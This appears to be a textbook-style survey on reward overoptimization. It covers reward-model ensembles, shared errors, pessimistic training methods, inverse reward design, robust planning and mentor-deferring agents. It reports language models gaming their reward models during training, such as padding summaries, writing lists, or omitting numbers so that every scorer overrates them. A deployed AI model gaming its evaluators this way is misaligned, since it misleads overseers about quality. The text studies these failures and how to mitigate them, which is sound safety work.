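Varying the models' pretraining added 2.7 points, more than the 2 points added by combining five models with the same pretraining. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining had made the members of their ensemble too similar.

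The judge had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. It also rated ensembles above single models on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did significantly better than those with shared pretraining on Reddit summaries, but not on the assistant task. PaLM 2 also found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse, which suggests that the first judge's ratings were too high.

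Pessimism itself did little here, since the differences between rules were small and the mean was usually at or near the top. The worst-member rule generally did worse, although it and a standard-deviation penalty slightly beat the mean for Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models. Hahami and colleagues point out that the worst-member rule discards every score but the lowest, which is harmful when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit of pessimism depends on how much of the error is specific to individual members. Coste and colleagues' tiny models with noisy labels probably made many errors that other members did not share, which a pessimistic rule can catch.

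### Mistakes that no member notices

Even the ensembles with different pretraining had flaws that training exploited. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained language models had drifted from the human data, and found five:

- The assistant wrote lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data had a list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but after training the figure was about 50%.
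- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers. (A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.)

Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to answers with these changes. The preferred Reddit summaries in the human data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so each model could learn to favor length, even at lengths it had never seen. The lists are more surprising, because people had shown no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can lead the language model to produce unfamiliar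 answers that every reward model misjudges in the same direction.

To see what this does to the pessimistic rules, suppose five reward models score two summaries. CONCISE has a true quality of 5, and PADDED, which is far too long, has a true quality of 3.

| Summary | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Worst member | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCISE | **5** | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
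| PADDED | 3 | 6.8, 6.9, 7, 7.1, 7.2 | **7** | **6.8** | 0.02 |

Every rule chooses PADDED. The pessimistic rules prefer it by a wider margin than the mean does, because the members disagree more about CONCISE.

### How many opinions an ensemble contains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error reduces the value of an ensemble. Suppose each of k members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k²:

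[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² / k_eff, where k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective size k_eff is the number of independent members that would be equally accurate on average.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Limit as members are added | none | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

An ensemble of 100 members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to about two independent members, and adding more would never raise that above two. If the correlation were reduced to 0.1, just five members would be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. This is a strong argument for spending money on different pretraining or different data before a larger ensemble.

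In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four real judges had an effective size of about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would have an effective size of only about 1.8. These figures are rough because the errors were measured against another learned judge instead of the truth. Independent noise in that judge would make the effective size look too small, while errors it shared with the four would make it look too large.

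They also compared six ways of combining judges on mathematics problems, with five judges and 32 candidate answers per problem. The mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of 120 test problems, the worst-member rule and an uncertainty penalty for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. None of the rules was reliably better or worse than the mean. Using the whole ensemble raised accuracy by 2.8 points over the average single judge, and the winning answers' scores were less inflated. However, the language model that wrote the answers was so weak that only 3% of them were correct and only 41% of the problems had a correct candidate, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

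### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose each member's error is a shared part c plus an individual part uⱼ, all independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k
expected disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The shared part doesn't appear in the second line. With a hundred members and a variance of 0.5 for each part, the mean error has a variance of 0.505 and the expected disagreement is 0.495. If the variance of the shared part rises to 5, the variance of the mean error rises to 5.005 and the disagreement stays at 0.495.

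No calculation that uses only the members' scores can reveal an error they all share, because raising an answer's true quality by some amount and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. The five scores for PADDED fit a true quality of 7 with no shared error, but they also fit a true quality of 3 with a shared error of 4. A pessimistic rule that uses only these scores must treat the two cases alike.

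This matters more the harder the language model searches. Afrin and Shihab consider K candidates, from which the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. Let v be the variance of the mean error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Then, apart from any offset that applies to every answer to the prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

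√(2v log K)

The average loss of quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice this amount. For members with an error variance of 1, the bounds on the winner's excess score are:

| Ensemble | v | K = 16 | K = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.35 | 4.34 |
| 5 members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| 100 members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.67 | 3.09 |
| 5 independent members | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.94 |

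The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so going from 16 candidates to 12,500 less than doubles the bound. Five independent members have a lower bound with 12,500 candidates than a single member has with 16. But the search can always be extended, and adding members to the ensemble does not reduce the shared part of v.

The upper bound can be well above the actual optimizer's curse. For ten worthless options with independent errors, the bound is 2.15, while the curse averages 1.54. The bound is also less reassuring for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling, because the proof requires the errors to remain well behaved given everything the search has already tried. A language model that keeps adjusting to its reward model can violate this condition, because it starts to produce mostly the kinds of answer that every member of the ensemble overrates. This may have happened with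 the assistant that learned to write lists.

### What an outside check adds

To find a shared error, someone has to compare the scores with information from outside the ensemble. A careful reader who gives PADDED a 3 exposes the error. For some tasks the check can be exact, as when a program compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution.

Most outside checks are noisy, and their noise looks like an error the members share. Suppose a check's score equals the true quality plus an independent error with variance 1. Every member will then seem to be wrong by the same extra amount on each answer. If the members' mean error really has a variance of 0.6, it will appear to have a variance of 1.6.

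Afrin and Shihab show that a second check removes this effect if its errors are independent of the first check's and the ensemble's. The researcher measures the ensemble's error against each check separately, then takes the covariance of the two measurements instead of the variance of either. Each check's own errors appear in only one measurement, so they cancel out on average and leave 0.6. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy check inflated the estimate by roughly the variance of its noise, while the two-check estimate was within 0.002 of the true value at every noise level.

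Good second checks are hard to find for real tasks. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the judges must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, where no program can check which is right. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the guarantee they calculated was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would take around 100,000 pairs.

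### Newer methods that still rely on spread

The scores from 2023 are out of date because they came from language models and reward models that were tiny by current standards. Researchers now mostly accept that a single reward score is unreliable, and they are looking for ways to be cautious about it that take less compute or work better.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues propose making it more costly for the language model to change the probability of an answer when the reward models disagree about it. The ideal result is

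π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / (β · σ²(x, y)) )

where r̂ is the estimated reward and σ² its variance. An answer with a very uncertain score keeps close to its original share. They illustrate this with three possible answers, of which the worst also has the most uncertain score. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, an ordinary policy ended up worse than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the cautious policy. But the simulation assumes that each score is right on average and that errors on different answers are independent. It also gives the cautious policy the correct variances. None of this would hold for PADDED.

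Pan and colleagues use their calibrated intervals to adjust a popular training method that compares each answer's score with the average of a small group. In their example, one of four answers ignores a request to be brief and gets a freak score of 20. This raises the group's average to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 counts as slightly below average and training discourages it. Their remedy multiplies each answer's influence by

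signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance for that answer)

This has the same form as the weight that shrinks an uncertain estimate towards a prior mean. The remedy makes sense if the freak score has a wide interval, but Pan and colleagues provide little evidence about what happens with the language models.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the human comparisons themselves, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO also overoptimizes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The paper proposes PEPO, which splits the data into separate parts and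 trains one language model on each. PEPO gives each answer roughly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose one model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. The lowest values are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.1, which become 0.75, 0.08 and 0.17 after rescaling. This shifts probability toward the answer that both models consider likely and away from the two they disagree about.

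With only two or three members, PEPO's win rate levelled off and did not fall. At the best point in training, its answers beat the starting model's answers 76.1% of the time for one language model and 87.2% for another, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival pessimistic methods. In two of the models tested, adding more members made the results worse, because each member then had less data to learn from. Barla and colleagues also prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, a guarantee much like those for lower confidence bounds. The proof applies only to finite lists of prompts and answers. The amount of data it requires also grows so fast with the number of possible answers that it has little bearing on free text, so the experiments are better evidence for the method.

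Another way to save computing is to merge the ensemble's members before using them. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copy parts of one language model into eight "experts", train them together as a reward model, and then average the experts' parameters to get a single model of ordinary size. They repeated the main features of Coste and colleagues' test with newer small models and a gold model of 13 billion parameters. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the gold score for a single ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. The merged model generally did better than ensembles of four that used the mean, the worst-member rule or a variance penalty, but its gold scores also declined after their peak. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the merged model, so its scores might not reveal an error the two share.

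### Penalising what the data do not support

An ensemble can give PADDED a high score because none of its members were trained on summaries that long. Two recent methods are more promising for errors like this because they don't depend on disagreement among the members.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. They first train it in the usual way, then repeat three steps:

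1. The language model writes several answers, and the current reward model picks its favourite.
2. Training lowers the score of that favourite relative to answers from a reference policy.
3. At the same time, training penalises the reward model for failing to predict the human comparisons.

A score can stay high after this only if the human data support it. PADDED's score would fall unless lowering it made the model worse at predicting people's choices. On Reddit summaries, the best-of-n win rate against human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

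Xu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The language model moved a long way from where it started and still performed well. They argue that a KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism, too weak for some bad policies and too strong for good but unusual ones. Their result supports the second claim. Caution at one stage may also cause trouble at the next, though the evidence is limited. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that language models kept closer to their starting point in a first round of training exploited their reward models more in a second, but the study compared only three settings.

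Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar answers directly, without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly for unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. They trained the network only on the school mathematics problems and tested it on two other sets as well. The table shows the accuracy of the answers chosen from 512 candidates.

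| Score used to choose | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | **81.1%** | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | **11.9%** | **22.1%** |

Subtracting the penalty helped on all three sets and removed most of the damage on the first. But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer did almost as well on the first set and better on the other two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding strange answers, and the reward model seems to add little or even do harm. Avoiding strange answers is fine when the language model's typical answers are its best ones, but the penalty would also lower the score of an answer that is unusual because it is better.

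## Planning under an inferred reward and the choice of a baseline

A hand-written reward can fail in the same way as a learned one. It fits the situations its designer had in mind, and its values elsewhere may be arbitrary. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She considers only dirt and grass, and the reward works for those. When the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight in if it takes the reward literally.

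### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, while inverse reward design infers the intended reward from the one a designer wrote and the environment they wrote it for. Its main assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the intended reward.

Let φ(ξ) be a list of feature counts for a path ξ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. The reward for the path is w · φ(ξ), where w has one weight for each feature. Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the ones the designer wrote, and M for the training environment. Then

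P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

where the average is over the paths the robot would take in M if it pursued w̃. A larger β means a more skilful designer. If φ̃ is the average list of feature counts on those paths, Bayes' rule gives

P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has a dirt route of six squares and a grass shortcut of four. Each dirt square costs 1, and the robot doesn't know whether each grass square costs 1 or 3. With β = 1, Alice chooses between a reward that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the dirt reward. If grass costs 1, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −4, so Alice would write the dirt reward with probability 0.12. If grass costs 3, the shortcut is worth −12 and the probability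 is 0.998. A robot that started with even odds now assigns probability 0.89 to the higher cost.

It learns nothing about lava, though. The training map has none, so the lava count is zero for every reward Alice could have written, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). Weights of −100, 0 and 100 all fit equally well. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. Alice's reward may give lava a weight of 0, but any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in training.

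Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The inference depends on what else the speaker could have said. In Alice's case, no alternative weight for lava would have made a difference.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. Another replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as if it had watched an expert demonstrate it β times.

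### Lavaland

The posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Ramachandran and Amir showed that only the mean of the posterior affects the choice of a robot that maximises its average reward, so if the prior for the lava weight is centred on zero, the robot treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the posterior and have the robot pick the path with the best worst-case reward over that set.

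They tested this in Lavaland, a grid with four terrains: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They ran four versions:

- Side effects: the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training.
- Reward hacking: two sensors each had their own features for dirt, grass and target. They agreed in training, but at test time lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
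- Raw observations: there was no lava feature. Each terrain produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.
- Classifier features: the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, then attached rewards to the labels.

In the first three versions, the cautious robot entered lava in a substantially smaller share of runs than a robot that took the written reward literally. The raw-observation result is the most impressive, because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many linear rewards fit the three familiar terrains equally well but give very different values to lava's unusual readings. Some of them penalise lava heavily, and a robot using the worst-case rule plans for those.

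Classifier features were much harder for both robots. The literal robot does badly because a single mislabelled lava square is enough to draw it in. If a map has five lava squares and each has a one in three chance of looking like the target, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the cautious robot's worse results to the labels being a non-linear function of the readings, so that the robot has to find a linear reward that reproduces behaviour planned from the labels and also work out how uncertain that reward is.

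The experiment compares the whole method with taking no precautions, so it doesn't show how much the inference contributes. In the first version, a robot that avoided any terrain missing from its training map would also have stayed out of the lava. The inference should matter more in the reward-hacking version, where each sensor reading is familiar and only the combination is new.

The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a linear reward might not be able to capture what Alice wanted. And the model treats a designer's mistakes as random, whereas real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect asking the designer questions to be an important remedy.

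### One worst case for the path, or one for every step

There are two ways to apply the worst case to a path with several steps. The robot can choose a single worst reward function for the whole path:

score(ξ) = min over w of Σₜ w · φ(sₜ)

Or it can choose a new one at each step:

score(ξ) = Σₜ min over w of w · φ(sₜ)

Suppose there are two plausible rewards and two paths, each with two steps.

| Path | Under reward 1 | Under reward 2 | Whole-path score | Per-step score |
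|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIXED | 5, then −2 | −2, then 5 | **3** | −4 |
| PLAIN | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 2 | **2** |

MIXED is worth 3 under either reward, so the whole-path rule accepts it. The per-step rule scores the first step under reward 2 and the second under reward 1, for a total of −4, so it rejects MIXED in favour of PLAIN even though no plausible reward makes both steps of MIXED bad.

*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) describes the same effect in general. An algorithm that takes the worst case separately at each state is in effect planning against a larger set of rewards, one containing every combination of the original rewards' values at different states. Two rewards that differ at 20 states can produce over a million combinations. The agent may therefore be far too cautious in a large environment. Epstein and Schneider's sets of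 priors have the same structure and drawback.

The whole-path rule is harder to compute because the robot can no longer score each state separately. But a policy's return is linear in the reward, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, uses this to show that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state, provided the set of rewards is closed and bounded. That policy may have to randomise as a hedge, like the coin toss between black and yellow in the three-colour urn.

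In Lavaland, however, the per-step rule did substantially better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the robot had only a sample of the posterior. The per-step rule works if each dangerous terrain is penalised by at least one sampled reward, even if the reward differs between terrains. The whole-path rule needs a single sampled reward that penalises all of them. Suppose there are three dangerous terrains and each sampled reward has an independent one in four chance of penalising each one. With ten samples, there is an 84% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one reward, but only a 15% chance that at least one reward penalises all three. If so, the per-step rule's extra caution made up for a poor sample, and the result is only weak evidence for the rule when the robot can represent its posterior well.

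### The baseline problem

Both versions depend on where the rewards have their zero. Take two actions and two plausible rewards:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 2 |

If we measure payoffs against B, A is worth −2 under reward 2 and 2 under reward 1, while B is worth 0 under both. The worst cases are −2 for A and 0 for B, so the agent chooses B. If we measure against A, B is worth −2 under reward 1 and 2 under reward 2, while A is worth 0 under both, so the agent chooses A. The choice changes even though the difference between the two actions under each reward stays the same. An agent that maximises average reward ranks the actions the same way under either baseline, because subtracting a baseline changes every action's average by the same amount.

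The baseline action always scores 0, so the worst-model rule chooses it unless another action does better under every plausible reward. In the running example, the rule chose COIN over NOVEL. With NOVEL as the baseline, it chooses NOVEL instead, because the worst case is 4 − 9 = −5 for COIN and 2 − 9 = −7 for SAFE.

In inverse reward design, the evidence can't settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the feature counts in training leaves the posterior unchanged, so the posterior carries no information about where zero should be. They consider three baselines:

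- The initial state: every plausible reward gives the starting state a value of 0. When the rewards disagree a lot, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- Training behaviour: the robot subtracts w · φ̃, which is what its behaviour in training would be worth under each reward. When in doubt, it tries to reproduce the feature counts it would have seen in training.
- Other paths: the robot subtracts log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ, which is large if a reward makes many paths valuable. The score then becomes the log probability of the path for an approximately optimal agent with that reward. Roughly, this corrects for how much reward is available in total.

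To see how the three differ, suppose that A and B are the only paths, that staying at the start yields 0 under both rewards, and that the training behaviour yields 2 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2.

| Baseline | Its value under rewards 1 and 2 | A minus baseline | B minus baseline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | B |
| Training behaviour | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 2 | A |
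| Other paths | 3.13, 2.13 | −0.13, −2.13 | −2.13, −0.13 | tie |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three baselines in Lavaland before their main experiment, and the one based on training behaviour worked best. They think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so a path similar to those in training was usually available. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. This seems right, since staying put is a sensible default for a robot in a field but a bad one for a car on a motorway.

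Designers can also shift the zero without meaning to. Reward shaping, a common way to speed up learning, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Along a path, all the added terms cancel except the first, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, the average of −Φ over starting states. A set of plausible rewards can therefore contain many that rank all policies identically, as Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They keep one reward from each such group so that the search for a worst case doesn't waste time moving between equivalent rewards. They prove that this leaves every policy's worst case unchanged, but the proof requires Φ to be 0 at the start, so that shaping leaves returns unchanged.

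The choice of representative would otherwise matter. Liu and colleagues use a toy problem in which two actions lead to the same next state, so only the difference between their rewards affects the ranking. They mention two representatives, one that gives the second action a reward of 0 and one that centres the two rewards on 0. If we applied these to A and B and ignored later rewards, the first would make B the baseline and lead us to choose B. Centring would make A worth 1 and −1 and B worth −1 and 1, so the two would tie.

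Other ways of defining the set of plausible rewards also leave the zero point of each reward undetermined. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its correlation with other rewards, so a method like this has to set the zero point some other way before taking the worst case.

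### The free constant in reward models

Reward models for language models have the same problem. Their predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a model fits the data equally well if any constant C(x) is added to all its scores for prompt x. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the members of an ensemble have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores are meaningless.

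Suppose A and B are now two answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as in the table above. The first model gives them 3 and 1, and the second gives them 0 and 2. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the worst-member rule picks B. If the second model had happened to learn scores 5 points higher, it would give A and B 5 and 7. The lowest scores would then be 3 and 1, and the rule would pick A. Both of these scores would come from the first model, so the ensemble would just follow whichever member had the lower constant.

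A variance penalty has the same problem. Adding 5 to the second model's scores reduces the variance for A from 2.25 to 1 and raises it for B from 0.25 to 9, so the penalty favours B before the change and A after it. The two answers have equal means in both cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues correct this during training. For each pair of answers, with y⁺ the preferred one and y⁻ the other, they add a small penalty to the loss:

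η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

This pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. The constant has no effect on how well the model predicts preferences, so the penalty can determine it without changing the difference between the two scores. In the example, the first model's scores become 1 and −1 and the second's become −1 and 1, whatever constants they started with. The worst-member rule then treats A and B equally, which is reasonable when the two models prefer different answers by the same margin.

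In effect, the baseline for each prompt is now the average reward of the answers that people compared. This is similar to measuring a robot's path against its training behaviour. It makes the ensemble members comparable where there are data, but their constants may still differ on prompts unlike those in the training set. Reward models that learn from labels on individual answers, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, have no free constant, so they don't need the correction.

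### Trading average reward against the worst cases

A robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has less reason to worry than a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this contrast to argue that a designer should be able to choose how cautious an agent is. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior over reward functions, which can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design. It then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

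m · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − m) · CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

where R is the uncertain reward function, ψ measures how well the policy does under it, and CVaR is the average over a chosen worst fraction of the reward functions. At m = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and at m = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the running example, with the worst fifth of the models, NOVEL gets the same score as under Ellsberg's rule, with m in the place of the agent's confidence in its best estimate.

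BROIL applies its worst case to the whole return, so it avoids the excess caution of the per-step rule. For a finite environment with known dynamics, Brown and colleagues write the problem as a linear program whose variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A laptop could solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

Brown and colleagues first tested the method on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and that chance grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and computed the CVaR over the worst 1%. The risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest state and did so at random some of the time in the two states before it. Policies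 in between gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

Brown and colleagues build the choice of baseline into ψ, which is the policy's return in the robust version and that return minus the demonstrator's in the regret version. They compared the two in a grid of red and white squares with unknown costs, where a single demonstration went to the exit over white squares only. The demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red squares. With all the weight on the worst 5% of reward functions, the robust policy took a shortcut through one red square, while the regret policy avoided red completely.

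A simplified case shows why. LONG crosses five white squares, as the demonstrator did, and SHORT crosses two white squares and one red.

| Possible costs | LONG | SHORT | LONG minus demonstrator | SHORT minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 1, red 6 | −5 | −8 | 0 | −3 |
| White 4, red 5 | −20 | −13 | 0 | 7 |
| Worst case | −20 | **−13** | **0** | −3 |

The worst case for returns is that every square carries a large penalty, which favours the path with fewer squares. In the regret version, that possibility doesn't count against LONG, because the demonstrator would have incurred large penalties on white squares too. The main danger is then that red squares are much worse than white ones. The regret version makes sense if the demonstrator was competent and the aim is to do no worse than the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator was careless, the agent is matching a poor standard.

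Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with LPAL, which plans for the worst case relative to the demonstrator, and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral. Both are designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts, and both produced very random policies. LPAL's policy avoided red but didn't always reach the exit quickly, and the maximum entropy policy sometimes moved away from the exit. The regret version of BROIL had a better average return and better worst cases than either method. But the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL optimises, so it shows that the optimisation works, not that the posterior is accurate. Brown and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

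Later work has removed some of the practical limits. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions and to environments with unknown dynamics. It reports large improvements over other imitation methods when there are few demonstrations and the reward is very ambiguous. The posterior was still difficult to obtain, because most methods had to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by first inferring the long-run value of each action and then calculating the rewards that would produce those values, which is much easier than planning. Their method is the first Bayesian one of this kind to learn from raw pixels, including in two Atari games. They recommend training it on some situations that the expert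 never visited, since those are where an agent most needs an estimate of its uncertainty.

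## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

A robot that can't tell whether something is lava or a pot of gold could ask for help. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine worst-case planning with a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for the agent. They want an agent that avoids disasters nobody thought to define in advance.

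The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. A world-model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent also has a list of policies the mentor might be following. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of its world-models and ranks them from most to least probable.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
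3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its posteriors, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
5. It lets the mentor choose if the mentor's figure beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it acts on its own policy.

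### How β changes the choice

Suppose the five models in the running example are no longer equally likely. The three that give NOVEL a payoff of 9 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the one that gives it 8 has 0.15, and the disastrous one has 0.05.

| β | Models kept | Their combined probability | NOVEL's worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 | 9 | NOVEL |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.95 | 8 | NOVEL |
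| 0.95 | 5 | 1 | −10 | COIN |

At β = 0.95, the first four models cover exactly 0.95, which isn't more than β, so the agent has to add the fifth. NOVEL's average payoff is 7.9 in every row, but its worst case drops by 18 points when the disastrous model enters the set, while COIN still scores 4.

Cohen and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so we add 10 to every payoff and divide by 20. At β = 0.95 the agent's best option is then COIN, with a worst-case value of 0.7. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would choose NOVEL, each option pays the same every time, and the random amount in step 5 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With probability 0.8 the agent draws a model in which the mentor earns 0.95, and it then defers with probability 0.25/2. With probability 0.15 it draws the model in which the mentor earns 0.9, and it then defers with probability 0.2/2. Its overall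 chance of deferring is 11.5% per step. Once the mentor has done the exploring that a pessimistic agent would avoid, by playing NOVEL and receiving an original payoff of 9, the disastrous model is refuted and the agent plays NOVEL by itself.

### Three guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that actual rewards never drop below some positive minimum. They don't show how long either result takes. They note that nobody has finite performance bounds for environments this general, and that some kinds of bound are impossible because an environment can contain traps.

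The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a doctored copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of the doctored copy, then with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. If E ever happens through a choice of action, the mentor was the first to choose it.

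The proof relies on the agent being unable to tell the two models apart until E occurs, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. The true model's probability can fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to a given fraction of its prior is at most that fraction. For example, it has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior. So if β is close enough to 1, the doctored copy probably stays among the models the agent keeps. Any plan that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a plan with a positive value or, if there isn't one, asks the mentor.

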